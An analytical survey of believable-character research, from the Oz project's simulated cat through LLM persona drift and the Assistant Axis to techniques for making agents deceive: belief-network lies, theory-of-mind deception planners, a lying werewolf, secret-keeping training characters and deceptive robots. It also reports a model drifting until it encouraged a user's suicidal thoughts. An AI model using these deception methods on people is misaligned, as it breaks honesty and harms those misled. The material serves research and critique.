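To find out what a believable character needs, the Oz researchers read what animators, actors and playwrights had written about their work. Loyall gives the fullest version of the resulting list of requirements, and Mateas gives a shorter one.

| Requirement | What it asks of the character | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Particular details of behaviour, thought and emotion in everything it does | Rick and Captain Renault in *Casablanca* both drink, but in different ways and for different reasons |
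| Emotion | Emotional reactions, shown in ways that suit the personality | One character shouts when angry and another goes quiet |
| Self-motivation | Action that comes from its own drives as well as from outside events | An animated dog looked into the camera and snorted, and the animators felt it had come to life |
| Change | Growth over time that fits the personality | A simulated cat comes to like a person it used to dislike |
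| Social relationships | Behaviour towards others that depends on who they are | Thumper would probably not treat Pluto on the ice as he treats Bambi |
| Consistency of expression | Words, face, posture and movement that all convey the same state | A mime exaggerated his smile to get a laugh, and it took the audience a full minute to forget it |
| Illusion of life | Basic abilities, such as doing several things at once and reacting promptly | A man stirs a sauce while he watches television |

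Loyall's last requirement came from building agents. Playwrights never mention that a character should be able to walk and talk at the same time, because any actor can, but a programmer has to build that ability in. The requirement also includes limits. A character that always answered a minute late would not be believable, and one that answered too fast might not be either.

Personality mattered most to him, but giving each character its own personality conflicts with normal engineering practice. A programmer who needs ten characters to cross a room would like to write one walking routine and use it ten times. Thomas and Johnston held that no two characters should ever do something the same way, and they treated the walk as one of an animator's main ways of showing who a character is. Making a character change believably is difficult for a related reason. Software that learns from experience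 will change, but it may not change in the way that particular character would.

This list of requirements is based on what successful artists have learned from practice and what the Oz group noticed when people tried its agents. For example, Loyall observed that visitors became more interested in the agents when they realised that the agents often acted without prompting. This evidence is good reason to take the requirements seriously as advice, but establishing that each one is necessary would take experiments that remove them one at a time.

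### Oz's simulated cat

In *Integrating Reactivity, Goals, and Emotion in a Broad Agent*, Bates, Loyall and Reilly (1992) describe how they built several of these requirements into Lyotard, a house cat living in a simulated home that a human player could enter. Lyotard's design, called Tok, was broad but shallow. It gave the cat many abilities, each only as deep as it had to be to keep the player immersed in the story. Much artificial intelligence research at the time instead modelled a single ability, such as reasoning or language, in depth.

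Tok runs in a loop of sensing, thinking and acting. It first takes a snapshot of what Lyotard can perceive and merges it into a rough model of the house, which may be incomplete or wrong. A component called Em then works out what he feels. Its rules, adapted from a theory by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, derive emotions from how things bear on the character's goals, standards and attitudes:

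- When a goal succeeds or fails, Em generates happiness or sadness. When a goal might succeed or fail, it generates hope or fear.
- When an action meets or breaks the cat's standards, Em generates pride or shame if he did it himself, and admiration or reproach if someone else did.
- When he notices something he likes or dislikes, Em generates love or hate.
- Some emotions are compounds. Anger, for instance, is sadness plus reproach.

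Emotions fade, while attitudes and standards are fairly stable.

Em influences the cat's movements indirectly, by setting a few "behavioural features", such as content, aggressive or energetic, which affect Hap, the component that chooses actions. Hap has a library of ready-made plans for each goal, and each plan can include conditions under which it makes sense. If the cat is looking for his ball and comes across it by chance, the test for that goal succeeds and Hap drops the search. If a plan fails, Hap tries another. Hap does no planning of its own, which helps it respond to changes in the house.

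The features between emotion and action also let an author create different personalities from the same parts. Fear can make one character flee and another freeze. A character whose program overestimates the chance of failure will seem pessimistic, and one whose tests for success are too easy to pass will seem sloppy. Hap can also set a feature itself, for example to make an agent act friendly to achieve a goal when Em has generated no friendly feeling. This is roughly what Goffman called feigning.

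One event from a recorded session shows how the parts work together. Lyotard has explored the house and nibbled a potted plant, which satisfied his goal of amusing himself. Em made him mildly happy, the happiness turned on the "content" feature, and Hap chose a plan to find somewhere comfortable. He is now on a chair in the spare room, licking himself. Then the player, whom he dislikes, walks in:

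1. Em finds the stored dislike and generates mild hate.
2. The player's presence threatens the cat's goal of not being hurt. The goal might fail, so Em generates fear.
3. Hate and fear together raise the "aggressive" feature and lower the "content" one.
4. Hap checks the emotions behind the aggression, finds fear, and creates a goal of avoiding harm. The plan it selects for this goal is to run away.
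5. Lyotard jumps off the chair and runs to the sunroom.

The player follows the cat and pets him, and he bites. Later in the session the player pours sardines into his bowl. He eats them, and when the player pets him again he closes his eyes lazily. Em adjusts the cat's attitude to the player whenever the player makes him angry or grateful, so the sardines are probably why he doesn't bite the second time.

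Bates thought a believable character must above all show its emotions clearly and at the right time. Lyotard the cat does both when it flees. Hap reports to Em whenever a goal appears, succeeds or fails, so the emotion arises with the event that caused it, and a player who has just walked through the door can guess why the cat left. Making the character a cat also helped. Mateas remarked that people forgive puzzling behaviour in virtual pets because they don't always understand what real animals do.

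The session shows that the components can work together, but it is weak evidence of believability, since Bates and colleagues didn't measure how players responded. They called Tok an experiment and mentioned an objection that a broad agent may be impossible unless each of its parts is modelled in depth.

### Modelling a mind or creating a character

That objection is part of a longer disagreement over method. One side expects an accurate model of how people think and feel to produce believable characters once it has a body. The Oz group treated character as an art with its own rules, and used psychology where convenient.

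Mateas compared three ways of building James Bond as an artificial character. A traditional researcher would begin with a general theory of personality, with settings for traits such as introversion, and adjust the settings until they produced Bond. Mateas doubted that any reasonable number of settings could produce Bugs Bunny, Hamlet, the Terminator and Bambi. Researchers in artificial life would build simple mechanisms modelled on biology and let the character emerge from them, but the author would have to run the program to find out what emerged. An author using Hap would write down Bond's goals, from saving the world to opening a door, and his particular ways of pursuing them.

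In *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama*, Reilly (1994) said he was willing to give up psychological reality for tools that artists could use easily and adapt to odd personalities. Em came with default rules taken from a psychological theory, but an author could change them.

The dispute resumed when a workshop on modelling human emotion invited papers. In *Emotions for believable agents* (2005), a post on the group blog Grand Text Auto, Mateas rejected the idea that a believable character is just an application of such models. He also disliked the common practice of storing an agent's emotions as a list of numbers, such as 4.2 for anger and 3.1 for sadness. In the comments, a researcher who worked on models of human emotion agreed that realism and believability are at best indirectly related, and that the workshop was about realism. But he expected deep models of emotion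 to be essential for characters that interact richly with people, and called this an empirical question.

Loyall had already given a good argument for his expectation. An animator knows every situation a film character will meet and can decide each reaction separately, but the author of an interactive character doesn't know what the player will do. A rule written for one situation doesn't help when the player does something unforeseen, such as setting fire to the sofa. A character with a general model of threats and losses has a better chance of reacting sensibly. However, another commenter pointed out that an emotion system without visible consequences only makes a character look chaotic.

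Phoebe Sengers, who had also worked on Oz, argued in *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* that the usual methods of artificial intelligence produce behaviour that is fragmented, lifeless and hard to understand. She proposed organising an agent's actions so that a viewer can follow them as a story. For example, a viewer who sees a cat stop licking itself and bolt from the room will not understand why unless they also saw who came in.

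The Oz group was right that the audience decides whether a character is believable, so even a perfect model of human emotion could produce an unconvincing character. Such models might still help people build believable ones. The modellers and the Oz group were partly answering different questions, because the modellers wanted to learn about people and would have counted a realistic but dull agent as progress.

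### How language models get their characters

Language models offered another way to get broad behaviour. Their training text includes a great deal of fiction and other writing about people, so they can produce a plausible reaction to a burning sofa without anyone writing a rule for it or giving them a theory of fear. A designer then has to narrow them to one character, usually through instructions, stored memories or further training.

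The easiest way to give a language model a character is through instructions. Before the conversation, the designer adds a description of the character, such as a Socratic tutor who asks questions and doesn't give answers. The model then continues the conversation as that character might, with no change to its weights.

Stored memories give the character a past. A separate program records what happens and adds those records to the model's instructions when they are relevant.

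Further training changes a model's weights, and companies already use it to create the polite assistant that most users meet. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this Assistant as a character that models learn to play from selected conversations, rewards based on human feedback, and written principles. *Open Character Training* (2025) applies a similar method to other personalities. It uses a written "constitution" for the character and also trains the model on artificial texts in which the model reflects on itself. These texts improved the results, possibly because the model learned quirks from them that the constitution didn't mention. However, the experiments used only models with fewer than 10 billion weights and relied on other models to grade them, which the paper acknowledges could make the evaluation circular.

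### *Generative Agents*

The best-known attempt to give such characters a continuing life is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), now mainly of historical interest because its language model is several generations old. Its 25 characters lived in Smallville, a village in a simple video game, and all ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Each began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. The program split this paragraph into phrases and stored them as John's first memories.

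From then on it added a sentence to an agent's memory for everything the agent did or noticed, down to "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon became too long for the model to read, so whenever an agent had to act or speak, the program gave each memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved it. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10, and it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking one's crush out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using numerical representations of the two texts. The program rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and gives the model as many of the highest-scoring memories as the model has room for.

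With memory alone, the agents could not draw conclusions. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a student called Klaus chose Wolfgang, whom he met most often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added a step they called reflection. When the importance scores of an agent's recent memories total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for three questions that could be answered from them. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, prompts the model for conclusions that cite their evidence, and stores these as new memories that later reflections can build on. Once Klaus had reflections that he and a student called Maria both cared about research, he chose her.

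The third component was planning. When choosing Klaus's actions moment by moment, the model sent him to lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. Each choice was plausible by itself, but eating three lunches in a row was not. Park and colleagues wrote that optimising for believability in the moment "sacrifices believability over time". To avoid this, each morning the program had the model sketch the agent's day in five to eight parts, then divide those parts into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. If something unexpected happened, the model could decide that the agent should react, and the program then revised the rest of the plan.

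To test the components, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after two days of game time. They asked the agents about their views of themselves, memories, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflections. They put each question to the full version of the agent, three versions with components removed, and a crowdworker who had watched a replay of the agent's life and answered in its voice. One hundred people ranked the answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the ranks to ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video-game players.

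| Who answered | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full version | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Without memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the barest version. Park and colleagues put the gap between the full version and the barest at eight standard deviations, which exaggerates it, because the standard deviation in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more rankings come in. The full version's lead is still clear. On TrueSkill's usual settings, the ratings imply that a judge would prefer it to the barest version about 93 per cent of the time, and to the version without reflection about 70 per cent of the time.

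However, the experiment tested written answers, not the behaviour a player would see on screen. The judges could also read the agent's stored memories, so they could penalise an answer for being wrong as well as for being lifeless. The crowdworkers were a weak comparison, as Park and colleagues acknowledged, since a professional writer might have done much better. The design probably made the effect look smaller than it was, because the stripped-down versions answered using the full version's memories. If they had acted for themselves over those two days, they might have behaved less believably, for example by eating lunch again and again.

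Park and colleagues also looked at the village as a whole. They had given one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, a plan to run for mayor. After two days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy. The share of possible pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Isabella's invitation reached 12 agents, and five came. Three of the others had conflicting plans, and four said they were interested but never planned to go. People behave this way too, but the agents probably did so because the program failed to turn an invitation into a plan. The study had no comparison village without memory or reflection, so these figures illustrate what the design could do but don't show which parts of it were responsible.

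Some of the agents' failures came from retrieval. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but was not sure that there was a party. Other failures came from missing knowledge about the place, as when agents entered shops after closing time or walked in on someone in a single-person bathroom. The agents also embellished what they knew. Isabella said that Sam would make an announcement the next day, although nobody had told her this. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, evidently because the language model supplied a detail about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Invented details like Isabella's can make a character seem livelier to someone who doesn't check them, so an evaluation based only on impressions might reward them.

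Finally, the agents were too polite. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended conversations by telling him it had been good talking to him as always. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she eventually said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that the politeness came from the training that had made the model a cooperative assistant. This supports Mateas's worry about characters that emerge from a mechanism, since nobody had written Isabella to be so agreeable and the researchers discovered the trait by running the program.

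### Staying in character

Researchers now call this problem persona drift, and it can begin quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which the model LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Half of the conversations were interviews about the character's life and tastes. The others were ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. To see how a character had changed, they cut each conversation off at ten different points and asked the same test questions each time.

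The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined in both kinds of conversation, and declined faster when users wanted something done. On a personality questionnaire, each model's scores moved away from the character's and towards those it got without a character. The conversations were well within the amount of text each model could read, so the models still had access to their instructions. Another model did most of the grading, but its scores agreed reasonably well with one researcher's grades for a sample. The conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in a large collection of real ones, so most users would see only the beginning of the decline.

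Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found a trade-off between staying in character and answering well. The models generally followed instructions less well when they played a character, and their interview answers improved towards the ordinary level as the character faded. Models in character were also more willing to answer harmful requests at first, and became safer as they reverted.

Lu and colleagues looked for the cause inside three models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. The roles differed most along a scale with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. They then subtracted the average of the role recordings from the Assistant's to get a direction in the network's activity, the "Assistant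 Axis", along which they could measure how far a model had moved from the Assistant.

The models stayed near the Assistant during coding and other well-defined tasks, but drifted away when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues then limited how far the models' activity could move along the axis, which reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable.

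Lu and colleagues changed the models' behavior by pushing their activity along the axis, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. A small push away from the Assistant made models take on other roles more completely, and a large one often produced a mystical, theatrical style of speech. But the limit keeps a model in the Assistant character, so it doesn't help a game designer who wants a model to keep playing a pirate.

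Further training seems to keep other characters more consistent than instructions alone. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and measured how well a classifier could tell which participant a speech was meant to come from. The classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 between the early and late parts of a simulation when the models had only instructions, and by 0.080 after training. Training reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. With trained models, later speeches were often easier to attribute than earlier ones, perhaps because the growing transcript came to resemble the models' training data.

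Most of these measurements treat departure from the starting point as failure, whereas Loyall wanted characters to change. *SPASM* (2026) partly reconciles the two. Before each turn, it asks a fixed set of questions in a separate copy of the conversation, so that they don't influence what follows, and compares the meaning of the answers with those given at the start. The questions cover only attributes that should be stable, so a character could change its mind about a neighbour without counting as inconsistent, provided its designer had decided beforehand which attributes should last. Isabella's new love of literature would count as drift if her author had fixed her tastes. If not, someone would have to judge whether two days of other people's suggestions could plausibly have won her over.

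## How agents are built to deceive in words

Staying in character may require an agent to lie. A murder suspect in an interactive story would ruin it by confessing to the first player who asked, and interviewers who practise only on truthful characters learn little about people who lie. The simplest solution is for an author to write false answers into the script. Traum's *Non-Cooperative and Deceptive Virtual Agents* describes scripted suspects that the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies made for training. Trainees questioned several of them to work out who was guilty. Only the author was deceiving the trainees, because the suspects could not distinguish their deceptive answers from their sincere ones.

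To lie on purpose, a program needs a model of what the hearer believes, a way to predict how a message would change those beliefs, and a goal that the change would serve. Suppose an agent selling a used car lies that another buyer is interested. The agent must represent that the customer doesn't know about other buyers, predict that she will believe the claim and raise her offer, and have the goal of getting a higher price. Christian's *Strategic Deception in Agents* describes a "deception planner" with similar inputs: the deceiver's ulterior goals, the target's goals and abilities, and the relevant parts of the world.

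The game theory article *Lying and deception in games* holds that deception, unlike lying, requires a model of the audience, because a deceptive speaker must expect the message to leave the audience with beliefs farther from the truth. A speaker can lie without expecting the message to have any effect, so this definition of lying requires less than the traditional one, which includes an intention about what the hearer will believe.

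### Lying about a connected fact

Mouth of Truth, a simulator of deceptive strategies by De Rosis and colleagues, represents beliefs as a network of probabilities. Each node stands for a proposition, such as "it rained", and the links record how strongly one proposition bears on another. When the probability of one node changes, the program recalculates the others, so a speaker can change one of the hearer's beliefs by making a claim about another. *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) describes a case in which the speaker wants the hearer to doubt that it rained, and says that the floor outside is dry.

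Some made-up numbers, which do not come from Mouth of Truth, show how much such a claim can achieve. Suppose the hearer gives rain a probability of 0.5. She thinks the floor would be dry with probability 0.1 after rain and 0.8 otherwise. If she accepts that the floor is dry, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(rain | dry) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

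The speaker has nearly persuaded her that it didn't rain, without mentioning rain. But she has only his word about the floor. Suppose she thinks he reports honestly with probability 0.7, and otherwise says "dry" whatever the floor is like. She would then expect to hear "dry" with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37 after rain, and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 otherwise:

P(rain | he says "dry") = (0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.86) ≈ 0.30

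The lie has lost about half its effect because she doubts the speaker. At the same level of trust, the direct lie "It didn't rain" would have worked better, lowering her probability of rain to about 0.23. The indirect lie becomes useful when she suspects that he has a reason to deny the rain but sees no reason for him to lie about the floor. In this example, the claim about the floor works better if she thinks the chance of him reporting honestly about the rain is below about 0.57. De Rosis and colleagues therefore have the speaker consider the hearer's criteria for believing a message, including how plausible its content is.

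The calculation is the same if the floor really is dry because a roof covers it. The speaker can then mislead the hearer with a true statement, and a program that searches for the message with the greatest effect has no basis for favoring a false one.

The method depends on how well the speaker knows the hearer. According to Dias and colleagues, Mouth of Truth acts as if the hearer had the same beliefs and rules of reasoning as it does. If the hearer knows about the roof and the speaker doesn't, she will think a dry floor equally likely in any weather, so his claim won't change her view of the rain.

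*Deceiving in GOLEM: how to strategically pilfer help* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) describes an earlier program in which agents had a reason to lie to one another. The agents wanted to build different structures from the same blocks, so their goals conflicted. They could move blocks themselves or ask for help, and they differed in their abilities and in how readily they delegated work or took on other agents' goals. They could lie about their abilities, goals or personality. For example, an agent might claim that it couldn't move a block so that a helpful neighbour would move it. However, Dias and colleagues point out that GOLEM's agents could not lie about requests they had made or planned to make, because that would have required reasoning about other agents' reasoning.

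### Simulating the hearer

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) sets out each step an agent takes in deciding whether to lie. It uses belief-desire-intention agents, which store explicit beliefs and desires and commit to plans, called intentions. An agent called Ivan questions a deceiver called Donald. The paper's example uses abstract propositions, replaced here with claims about a used car. Ivan asks whether the car has passed an inspection. Donald knows that it hasn't and that it isn't safe, but he wants Ivan to think it is. He also knows that Ivan believes any car that has passed an inspection is safe.

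1. Donald simulates answering "no". Ivan would believe him and would not conclude that the car is safe, so this answer fails to achieve Donald's goal.
2. He simulates answering "yes". Ivan would believe him and conclude that the car is safe, which is what Donald wants.
3. He estimates the chance that the lie will work by multiplying Ivan's trust in him (0.4), his own skill at reading that trust (0.8) and his confidence in his model of Ivan (0.8). The result is about 0.26.
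4. He compares the estimate with a threshold set by his character. A reckless Donald lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75.

A cautious Donald has the higher threshold. If the three figures are equal, each must be at least about 0.91 before he will lie. The figures in the example are high enough for a reckless Donald to lie, but a cautious one tells the truth.

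Ivan has a character too. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if his trust is at least 0.25, while a sceptical one needs 0.75. If his trust is too low, Ivan believes the opposite of what Donald says. With trust at 0.4, the outcomes are:

| Donald's answer | Credulous Ivan | Sceptical Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious Donald truthfully says "no" | Believes him and is not misled | Believes the opposite and thinks the car is safe |
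| Reckless Donald falsely says "yes" | Believes him and thinks the car is safe | Believes the opposite and is not misled |

The sceptical Ivan therefore forms a false belief from a truthful answer and avoids one when Donald lies. Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome "unintended deception" and suggest that sceptical agents can end up giving themselves the false beliefs a deceiver would want them to have.

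This conclusion depends on the rule that a distrustful hearer believes the opposite of what he hears. Most people who distrust a car dealer would ignore his answer or look for the inspection certificate. The hearer in the rain example behaves more sensibly, because she allows for a speaker who says "dry" whether or not it rained. The less she trusts him, the less his claim changes her mind, but it never makes her more confident that it rained. Believing the opposite makes sense only if, like the man who complained about the traveller to Pinsk, she thinks the speaker tends to reverse the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues note that Donald would need a deeper model of such a hearer's mind to tell him the truth so that he rejects it.

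Sarkadi and colleagues also implemented the design in Jason, a programming language for agents of this kind, which labels each belief an agent acquires with its source. Donald can represent that Ivan thinks the car passed, that Ivan thinks it failed, or that Ivan has no view. He needs all three because his method works by giving Ivan a belief on a question where Ivan has none. The tests followed the rules through every combination of character and trust, without human hearers. They show what the rules imply given figures for trust and skill, but Sarkadi and colleagues leave open how an agent would calculate those figures.

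### One or two levels in a game of Werewolf

Donald has a one-level theory of mind, since he represents what Ivan believes about the car. With a two-level theory of mind, he would also represent what Ivan thinks Donald believes. Dias and colleagues tested whether the second level makes an agent a better liar. They used a simplified version of the party game Werewolf, built for MIXER, a system that teaches children aged 9 to 11 about conflicts between groups that play by different rules.

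Five animated characters play a game in which one is secretly the werewolf and the other four are potential victims. In each round, every character accuses another of being the werewolf, and the group then expels one player, who reveals their identity. The werewolf wins by surviving until only one victim is left. It has to lie whenever it accuses someone, because it knows the others are innocent.

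The victims use past accusations to work out whom to suspect. They suspect anyone accused by a player they trust, and anyone who helped accuse a player who turned out to be innocent. They stop suspecting a player who accuses someone they already suspect. They also assume an accused player will suspect the accuser.

Each agent keeps a separate model of every other player and runs its own inference rules inside that model to predict what the player will conclude. With three players and two levels of nesting, each agent needs six models. Two represent the other players, and each of those contains two more for what that player thinks the others believe. Three levels would require 14 models and four would require 30. The agent also tracks who could perceive each event, so that a whisper changes only the model of the player who heard it.

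The one-level werewolf can plan to eliminate victims who suspect it. It can also try to make one victim suspect another whom nobody has accused yet. The two-level werewolf has a strategy that human players often use, which Dias and colleagues call laying low. Suppose one victim, Ben, suspects another, Clara. The werewolf accuses Clara too, with the explicit goal of making Ben believe that it suspects her. Ben then believes the werewolf is a villager who thinks as he does.

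Each version played ten games against victims with one-level models. The one-level werewolf won none and never lasted four rounds. The two-level werewolf won two and survived 0.6 rounds longer on average. The difference in wins is weak evidence, because if two equally good versions won two of the 20 games between them, both wins would go to the same version nearly half the time.

Dias and colleagues also gave each werewolf different strategies, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the model's depth. Lying low works well against victims who stop suspecting anyone who shares their suspicions. That rule concerns what the victim believes about the werewolf, which a one-level agent can represent, so a one-level werewolf with the goal of not being suspected might have found the same strategy.

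Dias and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, 55 of them aged 19 to 25, and showed each a video of one game. They asked the viewers to work out who was lying, then had them rate statements from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree). Those who saw the two-level werewolf thought it was more intelligent, played better and responded more to what others did. They also agreed more strongly that it had deceived the other players. These differences were large and statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). They found the game more interesting and were more willing to play it, though these differences were smaller.

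The choice of videos weakens this evidence considerably. Each viewer saw a single game, and Dias and colleagues had chosen the best-scoring game for each version. The one-level werewolf had never won, so its viewers saw it get caught, while the best two-level game was presumably one of its two wins. Viewers may have called the two-level werewolf clever because it won. Showing several games of each version, including wins and losses, would have helped to establish whether viewers were judging the werewolf's lies or the game's result.

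The viewers never rated believability directly either. Dias and colleagues inferred it because viewers of the two-level game agreed more strongly that players behaved predictably and were easily deceived. Predictability seems a poor substitute, because a werewolf that accused the same player in every round would be predictable without seeming alive. Whether the other players accept the werewolf's accusations depends on its credibility, and a dull character could be credible too. The experiment gives some support to the idea that a liar benefits from considering what others think it believes, but provides little evidence about whether this makes the liar a more believable character.

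### Role-players with secrets

Training characters need to deceive for a different reason, which is to teach trainees how to deal with them. Traum describes several designs, each giving the character more control than the last over when it lies.

In one design, the author writes separate sets of answers for three levels of cooperation. A compliant character answers the trainee's questions, a reticent one evades sensitive questions, and an adversarial one lies. The program moves between these levels as the conversation changes the character's fear of the trainee, their respect for each other and the bond between them. A trainee can try sympathy, threats or bargaining and see what each achieves. But the program applies the current level to every question, so an adversarial character lies whenever it has a false answer.

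A later design lets the author decide, fact by fact, when a character will lie. For example, a character can lie about a name until the trainee offers protection, then answer truthfully. Students and other authors used this system to make more than a dozen characters, two of which teach people to detect deception. The design gives characters better reasons for lying, but the author has to mark every sensitive fact.

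Marking facts one by one is laborious because one fact can reveal another. Suppose a character wants to hide that he sells medicine from a clinic's storeroom. He might never mention the sales and still give himself away by explaining why the storeroom is empty. In a negotiation scenario called SASO4, the author marks only the secret itself and the character who mustn't learn it. The program then marks other items that would reveal it:

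- If a secret action has only one precondition, that precondition is secret.
- A task with a secret precondition is secret.
- A state that can result only from a secret task is secret.
- If only one task can bring about or remove a secret effect, that task is secret.

In the clinic example, the empty storeroom becomes secret if the sales are the only possible explanation for it. A character will not mention a secret item in a proposal, argument or answer while in contact with someone who must not learn of it, so the trainees have to separate the two virtual characters before either will discuss what is really bothering him.

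Eight people read a description of the scenario and judged which of its 76 concepts would reveal the main secret. The majority agreed with the program on 74 of them, and the participants split evenly on the other two. The agreement is good, but it comes from a single scenario, and most of the concepts were not secret. Traum acknowledges that the rules do not guarantee secrecy, and that marking a precondition secret can be too cautious when there are innocent reasons to talk about it.

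With these rules, an agent chooses what to withhold, which is easier than inventing a convincing falsehood. Withholding something openly is not deceptive, as when a bidding agent won't disclose its owner's limit. In SASO4, however, the characters must also seem to be negotiating seriously while they hide their real objection, so their silence is deceptive.

### Robots that choose a false signal

A robot can mislead without speaking, and the same method can be extended to speech. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) imagine a robot that must hide from soldiers overrunning its base. It can hide in one of three corridors and leave false tracks, sounds or signs of heat. They define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator.

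The robot first decides whether the situation calls for deception. It has a table of what it and the searcher would gain from each combination of their actions. It uses this table to calculate how much its result depends on the searcher's choice, and how far their interests agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the paper's examples, it deceives only if dependence is above 0.49 and agreement is below −0.33. A competitive situation with a dependence of 0.5 and an agreement of −1 meets both conditions, while a cooperative one with the same dependence and an agreement of 1 meets only the first.

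If the robot decides to deceive, it identifies the search that would be worst for it. When it is hiding on the left, this is a search of the left corridor. It then works out a false picture in which the left corridor looks less rewarding to the searcher and the other corridors look more rewarding. A small network of probabilities predicts how each signal the robot could leave would change the searcher's beliefs, and the robot chooses the signal that comes closest to producing the false picture. In one calculation, leaving heat, sound and tracks on the right makes the searcher 93 per cent confident that the robot is there.

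Wagner and Arkin tested the rule for when to deceive in 1,000 randomly generated situations. About 19 per cent met both conditions, and an agent that deceived in those situations did significantly better overall than one that never deceived. But the simulation assumed that the searcher would act on the false impression every time, or 80 per cent of the time in another version. The result shows that successful deception helps an agent in such situations, but the simulation did not test whether the robot could deceive a searcher.

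To choose the right signal, the hider has to know something about the searcher, since tracks won't fool a robot that has no camera. Wagner and Arkin therefore let the hider ask up to three questions about the searcher's sensors, and the searcher always answered truthfully. In Dias and colleagues' summary, the work showed that knowledge of the target affects whether the deception succeeds.

In a trial with physical robots, the hider knocked over markers on the way to one hiding place, then turned and hid in another. It fooled the searcher in 15 of 20 attempts, according to Discover's *A Hide-and-Seek-Playing Robot Learns How to Lie*. The hider failed five times because it had trouble knocking over the right markers. The searcher was programmed to treat fallen markers as reliable clues, so the success rate mainly measures how accurately the hider could drive.

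The searcher also had no chance to learn from being fooled, because each encounter was separate. *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) objects that the method picks the best false signal for a single action and is therefore unsuitable for strategic deception, which may take a series of moves. The table of gains also does not account for the possibility that a successful bluff could make the robot less credible later.

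Wagner, in *Lies and Deception*, extended the approach to spoken lies with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The robot looks at a playing card that the person never sees, the person guesses whether it is red or black, and the robot announces a colour. The person wins points for believing that the guess was right. In a competitive version, the robot gains points when the person believes the guess was wrong. A selfish robot lied every time the person guessed correctly, and never otherwise. A robot with an altruistic disposition lied only when the person guessed wrongly, so that the person would think the guess was right.

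The robot could announce either colour, and it chose the announcement that led to the points it preferred. It had no concept of lying, and its model of the hearer was simply that the person would believe whatever it said. This seems to be the minimum that purposeful lying requires, and it would fail as soon as people stopped believing the robot.

In a harder version, people could challenge the announcement, and the robot lost points if they caught it lying. People in orange prisoners' uniforms challenged 80 per cent of the time and people in green doctors' uniforms 20 per cent. A robot that applied its experience with each person to others in the same uniform lied to likely challengers in 25 per cent of rounds. One that learned about each person separately lied to them in 50 per cent, and one that learned nothing always lied. The robot that generalised from uniforms scored best, though all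 three lost points overall.

The robot had learned only how likely people were to object, not what they thought of the card. That was enough to decide whether to lie because the game offered only one possible lie. Wagner presents the work as a proof of concept, and the evidence fits that description. Each robot played only 24 rounds, and people challenged it on a preset random schedule rather than because they doubted what it said.

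### Deceiving without a hand-built plan

Deceptive signals can also arise without anyone designing a model of the hearer. Wagner and Arkin describe an experiment by Dario Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved ways of signalling to one another. Cooperative signals readily evolved when the robots in a colony were genetically similar, but when they were dissimilar and selection acted on individuals rather than colonies, some evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. Nobody had given these robots a goal of misleading others. The misleading signals survived because they benefited the robots that sent them.

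Language models can also deceive without a hand-built plan. A designer tells the model which role to play and what counts as winning, and the model draws on training text full of people bluffing, making excuses and changing the subject. If the model represents what the hearer believes, that representation is somewhere in the network's activity, and no engineer wrote it. A deceptive character of this kind is far easier to build than Donald or the werewolf, but it is much harder to find out why the character said something.

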